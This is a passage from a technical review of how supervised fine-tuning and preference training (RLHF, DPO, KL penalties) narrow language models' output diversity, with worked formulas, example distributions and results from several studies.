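The games come closest to isolating the effect of tuning, because they include base models, tuned models and a known target. In hide and seek, the large base model scored 20 points below perfectly random play and Llama Instruct scored 109 points below, so about a fifth of Llama Instruct's shortfall was already present before tuning. Across both sizes and all the tuned versions, the base model's share of the shortfall ranged from 19% to 45% in hide and seek and from 30% to 85% in rock paper scissors. Tuning therefore accounts for most of the shortfall in hide and seek, but sometimes for only a small part of it in rock paper scissors. In English style, the base model's share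 looks smaller still, since the Llama 3.1 base model shifted hardly more than human authors do within a text.

Tuning appears to strengthen the base models' biases and add new ones. The number 7 was already the base models' most common choice, and tuning made it dominant. But the base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance, so the avoidance of repeats must come from tuning. More than one stage of tuning contributes. In hide and seek, the large Tülu 3 model scored 45 points below the base model after SFT, and another 36 points lower after DPO.

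## Why does supervised fine-tuning narrow a model's output?

SFT uses the same next-token training as pretraining, and pretraining leaves a model fairly close to the variety of its corpus. It isn't obvious why a second round of the same training should make answers more alike. Wen and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, give the SFT loss, the quantity that training lowers, in its usual form:

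$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\,|\,x_i)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a prompt, y<sub>i</sub> is the demonstration (the desired response to that prompt), and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the demonstration.

Suppose a developer had unlimited demonstrations for one prompt, and let D(y) be the share of them that give response y. The average loss is then the cross-entropy, which, as in pretraining, equals the entropy of the demonstrations plus KL(D|p<sub>θ</sub>). Training can't change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when p<sub>θ</sub> equals D, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each response exactly as often as the demonstrations do. If the demonstrations give three answers in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that matches them has a loss of 1.03. A model that is too certain, giving the same answers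 90%, 7% and 3% of the time, has a higher loss of 1.55.

Nothing in the loss favours uniform answers, so the narrowing must come from demonstrations that vary less than real texts, or from training on too few demonstrations to reach the loss's ideal minimum.

### Good demonstrations that are too alike

In this made-up example, a question has three valid answers, which people give 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The annotators or models that write the demonstrations share a house style and give them 90%, 7% and 3% of the time. The developer's quality filter then happens to discard half of the demonstrations that give the two less common answers.

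| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers | Total variation distance from the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Teachers | 90% | 7% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Teachers, after filtering | 94.7% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 1.3 | 0.45 |

Every demonstration is good, but if a model learned the teachers' distribution perfectly, its effective number of answers would be about 1.5, roughly half the real figure. A small dataset makes this worse. If the teachers write 20 demonstrations, there is a 54% chance that answer C never appears, compared with about 1% if they gave it at its real-world frequency.

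There is little direct evidence on how filtering affects diversity. Guo and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5 wrote more varied stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Its stories covered 75% of the sentence structures in human stories, against 35% to 39% for the other three. Qwen's developers filtered its data only for quality, while the other models' developers also filtered for privacy and safety. But these model families differ in many other ways, and the filtering may have affected pretraining more than SFT.

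### One demonstration per prompt

If each prompt has a single demonstration, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work through one training step. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third, the step raises the third token's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others' in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. This lowers even sensible alternatives, so if the demonstration is "I like coffee", the probability of "tea" falls along with that of nonsense. The process has no natural stopping point until the alternatives' probabilities reach zero.

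In a real model this narrowing is incomplete, because the same parameters serve every prompt. A thousand requests for a story, each with one demonstration, still provide a thousand different stories, from which a model can learn that stories vary. Its output narrows when it instead fits each response to its own prompt.

*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) tested whether more demonstrations per prompt would help. It drew the responses at random from a fixed pool, so the number per prompt changed but the target distribution did not. For all seven models tested, cross-entropy on unseen responses fell steadily as the number rose. In the best setting, it was 0.071 to 0.161 per token lower than with single-response training, so the typical probability of the right token was 7% to 17% higher. This is a gain in conformity, though only to the responses in the dataset. Training on two random responses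 also gave a better fit than training on only the top-rated one.

Extra demonstrations have to differ in meaning, not just wording, to broaden the range of answers a model gives. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) also averages the SFT loss over several responses to each prompt, but deliberately uses responses that mean the same thing in different words. In the example above, that would teach the model more ways to phrase answer A but would not make it give answers B and C more often.

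### Repeated passes over the same data

Developers usually train on an SFT dataset for several epochs, or full passes through the data. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each epoch on Llama 3 8B. They trained the base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using only the answer to each as the demonstration, and tested it on 500 other problems. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

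| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. Chen and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical models and two problems. The first model always solves one problem and never the other, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The second has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It does worse with one attempt, but overtakes the first model at seven attempts and eventually solves both problems.

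The trained model came to resemble the first of these. With each epoch it gave a higher probability to its most likely answer to each test problem, and by the end only a small portion of its most confident answers were correct. Easy problems contributed most to this overconfidence. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones was already reducing the share of test problems solved when the model had many attempts. That makes sense, because once a model usually gets a problem right, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more certain.

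Fine-tuning also narrows a model's output when the demonstrations include reasoning, which leaves more room for variety than bare answers do. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2 2B for up to ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems, then drew 100 solutions to each test problem. The longer they trained the model, the fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic steps they found. The model put most of its probability on one answer and one line of reasoning.

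Dang and colleagues suggest that large models behave like a linear classifier that can separate its training examples perfectly. Training such a classifier makes its weights grow without limit and drives its probabilities to 0 or 1. They don't prove that this happens in language models, but say that something similar is likely. Ten epochs is also a lot of training, since Li and colleagues used three for general instruction data.

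### Fixed chat templates

Developers usually wrap every fine-tuning example in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Because the same markers come before every example response, a model could learn to associate them with a narrow way of answering.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' responses to the same requests, given with the full template and as a bare instruction. The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, completing stories and recommending books. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For short stories from the ROCStories collection, the mean cosine distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When the researchers asked one model for 1,024 random news items, the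 bare instruction produced items about sport, health and politics, while the template produced mostly science.

Researchers then removed the chat template piece by piece. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" still reduced variety compared with the bare instruction. The template also made the next token more predictable early in the response, which narrowed the range of likely continuations sooner.

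This could mean that the template itself narrows the output. Or a model trained only with templates may stop behaving like a tuned model when the template is missing. Separating these explanations requires a model tuned without the template. Yun and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same instruction data with and without it. The next table shows diversity, measured as mean cosine distance, and accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and checkable instructions (IFEval).

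| Training and prompt | Diversity, WritingPrompts | Diversity, ROCStories | Diversity, Story Cloze | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Trained and prompted with the template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 39% | 31% |
| Trained with the template, prompted without | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 24% | 16% |
| Trained and prompted without the template | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 44% | 31% |

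The model trained with the template but prompted without it was the most varied of the three, but its accuracy fell to roughly the base model's level, so much of its variety seems to come from undoing the tuning. The model trained and prompted without a template is a better test of the template's effect. It followed instructions as well as the templated model and was more varied on all three story tasks. It had most of the first model's extra variety on WritingPrompts, but only 31% on ROCStories and 18% on Story Cloze. Yun and colleagues describe its diversity as on a par with the first model's, but the results on these last two tasks don't support that. Templates appear to narrow output, but by less than the first experiment suggests.

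### Changing the loss as a test

If SFT narrows output by taking probability from every alternative without limit, a loss that takes less should preserve more variety. Li and colleagues built such a loss, called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation). It adds a second distribution, q, which determines how much each token gives up. The model and q have separate objectives:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\log p_\theta(y)]$$

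$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_\theta(y)] + \beta H(q)$$

The first line raises the probability of the demonstrations and lowers that of tokens drawn from q. The second is solved exactly when q is proportional to p<sub>θ</sub> raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, q equals the model's own distribution and GEM reduces to ordinary SFT. If β is below 1, q is more peaked than the model's distribution, so training takes most of the probability from the likeliest alternatives and less from the unlikely ones.

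The two objectives balance when q equals D. The model's distribution is then proportional to D raised to the power β, which is a flatter version of the demonstrations. At β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, the teachers' 90%, 7% and 3% become 79%, 13% and 7%. The effective number of answers rises from 1.5 to 1.9, still well below the real 2.8, because GEM has no data on how often people really give each answer. If the demonstrations had matched the real frequencies, GEM would make the model slightly too varied, with an effective number of 2.9.

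Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 61,000 examples, once with the ordinary SFT loss and once with GEM. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions was 0.42 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 after GEM. On the programming test HumanEval, both models solved about 33% of the problems in one attempt, but with 100 attempts per problem the GEM model solved 82.5% and the ordinary one 75.5%. For chat, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 32 answers and compare it with GPT-4's. The win rate was 50.4% for the GEM model and 47.3% for the ordinary one. Weight decay and adding noise to the inputs, two other common remedies for overfitting, left the entropy almost unchanged.

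Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on more models. They attribute the loss of diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the SFT data and forgetting what it learned in pretraining. They used GEM to counter the forgetting. To counter the neglect, they used focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows Self-BLEU on short instructions for the three models that had only been pretrained. Higher Self-BLEU scores mean more repetition. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

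| Model | Base | Ordinary SFT | Focal loss | GEM | Quality: base, SFT, GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 3.8, 4.2, 4.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 3.8, 4.3, 4.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 2.6, 3.8, 3.5 |

GEM prevented 53% to 67% of the increase in repetition, with a small loss in quality. This is good evidence that much of the narrowing isn't needed to teach a model to follow instructions.

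GEM's lower Self-BLEU is weaker evidence for the two causes. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM's training steps match those of ordinary SFT with the model's probabilities sharpened by a temperature of β. If training converged, a GEM model would behave like an ordinary SFT model sampled at 1/β times the temperature, or 1.43 times for β = 0.7. They point out that SFT stops long before convergence, so the two can differ in practice. Still, any method that flattens the output distribution will lower Self-BLEU, whether or not it prevents forgetting. Li and colleagues sampled both of their models at temperature 0.6 in these tests, so the ordinary model might have gained some of GEM's advantage at a higher temperature.

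Flattening alone is not enough. Li and colleagues found that a simpler method, adding a reward for entropy to the ordinary loss, put stray fragments of code and foreign words into the text, because the reward acts most strongly on tokens that are nearly impossible. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that an entropy reward during SFT raised entropy but did not improve the share of problems solved in 32 attempts. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that preserving diversity at some tokens is unnecessary and can reduce accuracy. Halfway through a calculation, for example, there may be only one correct next digit.

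### Small effects, and the breadth of the data

Some studies find that SFT hardly narrows output. Guo and colleagues compared stories across prompts and saw minimal change in OLMo's vocabulary, syntax or meaning after SFT. Li and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question, 32 for each of 100 questions, and diversity fell only slightly in their own figures. Self-BLEU rose from 26.4 in the base model to 28.9 after ordinary SFT, and mean cosine distance fell from 0.142 to 0.139.

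Klypa and Cherednichenko started from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and saw Self-BLEU on short instructions rise from 12.2 to 44.5. The baselines explain part of this disagreement. Li and colleagues showed their base model five example exchanges before each question, which they acknowledge restricts its output. They also trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, while Klypa and Cherednichenko's main results come from training on Alpaca, whose responses come from a single OpenAI model. That difference fits the teacher example, but the two studies also used different prompts and training methods, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

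The Think and Instruct lineages provide similar evidence. The lineage with only two teachers lost more diversity at SFT, although Instruct's different starting point makes the two harder to compare. The amount of narrowing also depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues report that after SFT the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it solved 92% of the problems, and 54% on geometry, where it solved 50%. They suggest that output narrows most on easy tasks with one dominant method.

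Training on a wider range of subjects may limit the narrowing, even with a single teacher. Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with responses from DeepSeek-R1. Diversity still fell, but the share of competition problems the model could solve when given many attempts kept rising, though more slowly than before. This run also used a larger model and half as many epochs as the Gemma experiment, and either difference could explain the milder effect.

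To isolate the effect of the training data, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared ten versions of LLaMA 7B, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. They measured whether a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded, which is a kind of narrowing that users want. On a test of general knowledge, switching between three wordings of the instructions changed the base model's accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points, and the tuned models' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the dataset. On reworded factual statements, the base model made the same prediction 81.9% of the time. The tuned models ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%, so one dataset made the model slightly less consistent. The study didn't measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary, but it shows that the effects of instruction tuning on the same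 model can depend on the data.

Wen and Chaudhuri divide one synthetic dataset into parts that influence the model differently, and train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each part with the ordinary SFT loss. Generating each answer with a randomly chosen adapter gives varied answers, even when every adapter always picks its most likely token. The variety was already in the dataset, but a single model that always picked its most likely token would have given the same answer every time.

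## Why does training on preferences and rewards narrow it further?

SFT trains a model to match a set of demonstrations. Preference tuning and RLVR instead use a reward, which scores one response at a time. Suppose a reward model gives one film review the highest possible score. A generator that writes this review ten thousand times gets the maximum average reward. Writing ten thousand different reviews can at best match that average, and will lower it if any of them scores less.

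Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example with two responses, the first of which 51% of people prefer. An accurate reward model scores the first one slightly higher, so a model that maximises reward alone will give that response every time. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

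Here π(y) is the model's probability of giving response y to a given prompt, and r(y) is the reward. The sum is an average of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so it is highest when the model always gives the response with the highest reward. The sum doesn't depend on how much the responses differ from each other or how often people write each of them.

Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, as Kirk and colleagues did, to keep the model close to a reference model, normally the SFT model. The penalty is the only term in this standard objective that can favour variety.

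### The balance between reward and penalty

With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, KL(\pi\,|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible π, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two terms:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

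The expression below the line is not yet a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its total, Z:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in the same form:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, KL(\pi\,|\,\pi^*)$$

J is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π\*. The ideal tuned model thus multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. For any two responses, Z cancels out of the odds:

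$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If one response scores 0.1 more than another and β is 0.05, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. The table applies the formula to a question with three answers, where B has a reward of 0.9 and A and C each have 0.8.

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
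|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 48% | 32% | 19% | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 76% | 7% | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% | 1.0 |

A strong penalty changes the model's answers very little. If the penalty is weak, the model almost always gives the answer with the higher reward, even when the difference in reward is small. Whether a penalty is weak depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, the penalty's strength.

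When two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. A reward that scored all good answers alike and all bad ones much lower would remove the bad answers and leave the good ones in their old proportions. If tuning still narrows the range of good answers, either their rewards differ slightly or training has not reached the optimum of its objective, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' experiment when a stronger penalty reduced variety.

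### Raters who prefer familiar text

Small differences in reward could come from the people who compare the responses. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, which it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be truer and better.

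They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives a response, because a base model has learned what people usually write. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{true}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where x is the prompt, r<sub>true</sub> is the real merit of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. In the optimum, exp(α log π<sub>ref</sub>/β) is simply π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power α/β, which gives

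$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{true}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At γ = 2, which occurs when α equals β, squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. At γ = 5 they become 92%, 7% and 1%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.4. This is equivalent to sampling whole responses from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ. The narrowing matters most for stories, jokes and opinions, where many answers are equally good and familiarity determines which ones the model favors.

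To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more likely under a base model was usually rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When the difference in likelihood increased by one standard deviation, the odds of the more likely response being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

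They also tested four other preference datasets with five base models. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't control for correctness, and a wrong or garbled response will probably be both unlikely and unpopular. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so the pattern there isn't a human bias. Even the HelpSteer test controls only for correctness. If clear writing is both more predictable and more helpful, raters who prefer it are not simply favouring familiar text.

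The size of the effect is also uncertain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the formula gives γ = 12.4, which is high enough to eliminate almost everything except the most likely answer. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, so γ is only about 1.1. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical text is favored in preference data, but it doesn't show that this alone causes mode collapse.

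More data wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their taste for conventional responses. It also notes that some models' outputs are more varied than the target on some datasets, so collapse isn't inevitable.

### How DPO reaches the same target

DPO does without a reward model, but it has the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives the reward that would make a given model optimal:

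$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>). The term with Z is the same for both responses and cancels. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of a winner w and a loser l:

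$$L = -\log \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{ref}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{ref}(l)}$$

Given unlimited judgements of every pair, the loss is lowest when h equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. If 51% of raters prefer the first response and β is 0.05, training multiplies the model's odds of producing it rather than the second by about 2.2. If 60% prefer it, the multiplier is 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward model would have the same effect in RLHF, so under either method the model can come to choose one response over the other almost every time, even if only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

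The two methods differ in how they get there. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\, \sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(w) - \nabla \log \pi(l)\big]$$

Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, but less strongly as h, the gap between them, grows. In RLHF, the model writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. In standard DPO the pairs are fixed, so no other response gets direct feedback. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while both responses become less likely, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. The probability they lose then goes to text that nobody has judged.

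Real datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair, in which case the theoretical optimum no longer limits h. If the same response always wins, the loss keeps falling as h increases, much as the SFT loss does when a prompt has only one demonstration. The weakening gradient slows the growth of h, and developers stop training long before h becomes very large.

DPO's effect also depends on how the responses in each pair differ. If the preferred and rejected responses are nearly identical, their contributions to the gradient almost cancel. Otherwise, the model learns whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, which may be a minor habit of style.

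### Does the penalty cause the narrowing?

Several papers start from the same optimum but blame different parts of it. Xiao and colleagues blame the reference model. They consider a tuned model unbiased if it gives each response in proportion to e<sup>r</sup>, so that its choice between any two responses matches the raters' preference. With the usual penalty and β = 1, the tuned model's probability of choosing a response from a pair is instead proportional to

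$$p_{ref}(y) \times p_{reward}(y)$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to one of tea, and the reference model already suggests coffee 80% of the time. Multiplying the two shares for each drink gives 0.56 for coffee and 0.06 for tea, so the tuned model suggests coffee 90% of the time. If the reference model suggests coffee only 1% of the time, the tuned model does so 2% of the time, even though most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. It occurs even with a perfect reward model, because a response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

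They checked how lopsided reference models are by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT-1.3B, a small older model. The reference model's probability of one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows. This makes the finding hard to apply to opinions. A model can express one opinion in millions of texts, so a huge gap in probability between two particular texts doesn't mean a minority view has disappeared.

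To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for entropy. But without a reference model, the small OPT model produced nonsense. Its perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of options per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A second version applied the entropy reward only to responses to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. This cut the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Matching preferences is different from conformity, because most people might prefer a polished film review to a rough one even if most real reviews are rough.

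GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse to the target as a whole, including the reward and the strength of the KL penalty, β. They note that β is often as low as 0.001, at which a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by more than 10<sup>43</sup>. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. The optimum does do this, but a response with odds of one in 10<sup>43</sup> will never appear in a dataset.

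GX-Chen and colleagues also reject a common explanation based on the direction of the penalty. KL(π|π<sub>ref</sub>) is called the reverse KL divergence and KL(π<sub>ref</sub>|π) the forward one. If one fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse divergence tends to select one peak, while minimising the forward divergence spreads the curve over both. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore blames reverse KL for the loss of diversity, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise calls it mode-seeking and argues for alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this behaviour comes from fitting a curve too simple to match the target, whereas a language model is flexible enough to match several peaks. They also show that a forward penalty has a different optimum:

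$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{ref}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a constant, greater than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This target can also be narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with a forward penalty, the best-rewarded strategy receives nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

A forward penalty still slows the collapse compared with a reverse one, though it doesn't prevent it. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1, answer B gets 71% with a forward penalty at β = 0.05 and 76% with a reverse one. At β = 0.01, the figures are 93% and 99.99%. As the penalty weakens, the other answers' share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under a forward penalty, but exponentially under a reverse one.

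RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers. In most of them that number was 1, which the model was already more likely to produce at the start.

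Their formula doesn't predict this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so a mild preference for 1 should stay mild, and no run should settle on 2. A likely explanation is that one number comes up more often in a batch by chance, training reinforces it, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance. Some of the collapse would then come from the training process rather than the objective.

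GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, changes the reward for every response that scores above a threshold. It picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely and gives each good response y the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{ref}(z) - \log \pi_{ref}(y)\big)$$

At the optimum, the last term cancels the reference probability of y, so all good responses become equally likely. With this reward, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gain was smaller for another Qwen model trained on open-ended chat. It gave an average of 4.1 to 4.6 functionally different answers with MARA, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 with two standard algorithms and 4.0 before training. Diversity measured with embeddings didn't improve. It was 0.220 before training, 0.186 to 0.193 with MARA and about 0.19 with the standard algorithms.

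Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty for giving majority opinions too much weight. As an example of the resulting sameness, Slocum and colleagues show three two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. All three are about a "Dr. Amelia", and each has an elderly or ailing father or grandmother. Their argument begins by splitting the penalty into two parts:

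$$-\beta\, KL(\pi\,|\,\pi_{ref}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{ref}(y)$$

The entropy H(π) rewards variety. The other part rewards responses that the reference model finds likely, so on its own it favours repeating the likeliest one. The usual penalty gives both parts the same weight. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, weights them separately. If η is the weight on entropy, the optimum becomes

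$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\, e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

This is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/η, which is equivalent to raising the temperature over whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so a single unlikely token can spoil a text. This difference is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that their method gives a better trade-off than temperature scaling. They also report that it is more accurate on difficult problems when given repeated attempts and produces a wider range of social viewpoints.

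*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disagrees about the KL penalty's role, arguing that the penalty only opposes a narrowing pressure that comes from expected reward itself. In its idealised model of training on reward alone, the log-odds between two outcomes change in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so a small advantage keeps growing until one outcome dominates.

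Much of the disagreement is about what the tuned model should be compared with. The penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves more variety than maximising reward alone, but it also preserves the reference model's biases. The next table shows what each objective would do with three equally good answers that have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Objective | Power applied to reference probabilities | A | B | C |
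|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias as strong as the penalty (α = β) | 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Ordinary penalty, unbiased reward | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Soft Preference Learning with the entropy weight doubled | 1/2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Preference matching (Xiao and colleagues) or MARA | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The best row for conformity depends on the reference model. If people really give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the ordinary penalty with an unbiased reward is exactly right, and the methods below it make the model's answers too even. But the reference is usually an SFT model, which may have learned 90%, 7% and 3% from its teachers, and the ordinary penalty would preserve that error. A power of 1/2 would flatten the answers to 68%, 19% and 12%, much as GEM does.

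### Elias and the lighthouse

Researchers can look for the source of narrowing by searching real training data for details that recur in generated stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The most common were "lighthouse" (51.2%), "keeper" (48.1%) and the names Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

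Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in OLMo 3's training data and in 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in its tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

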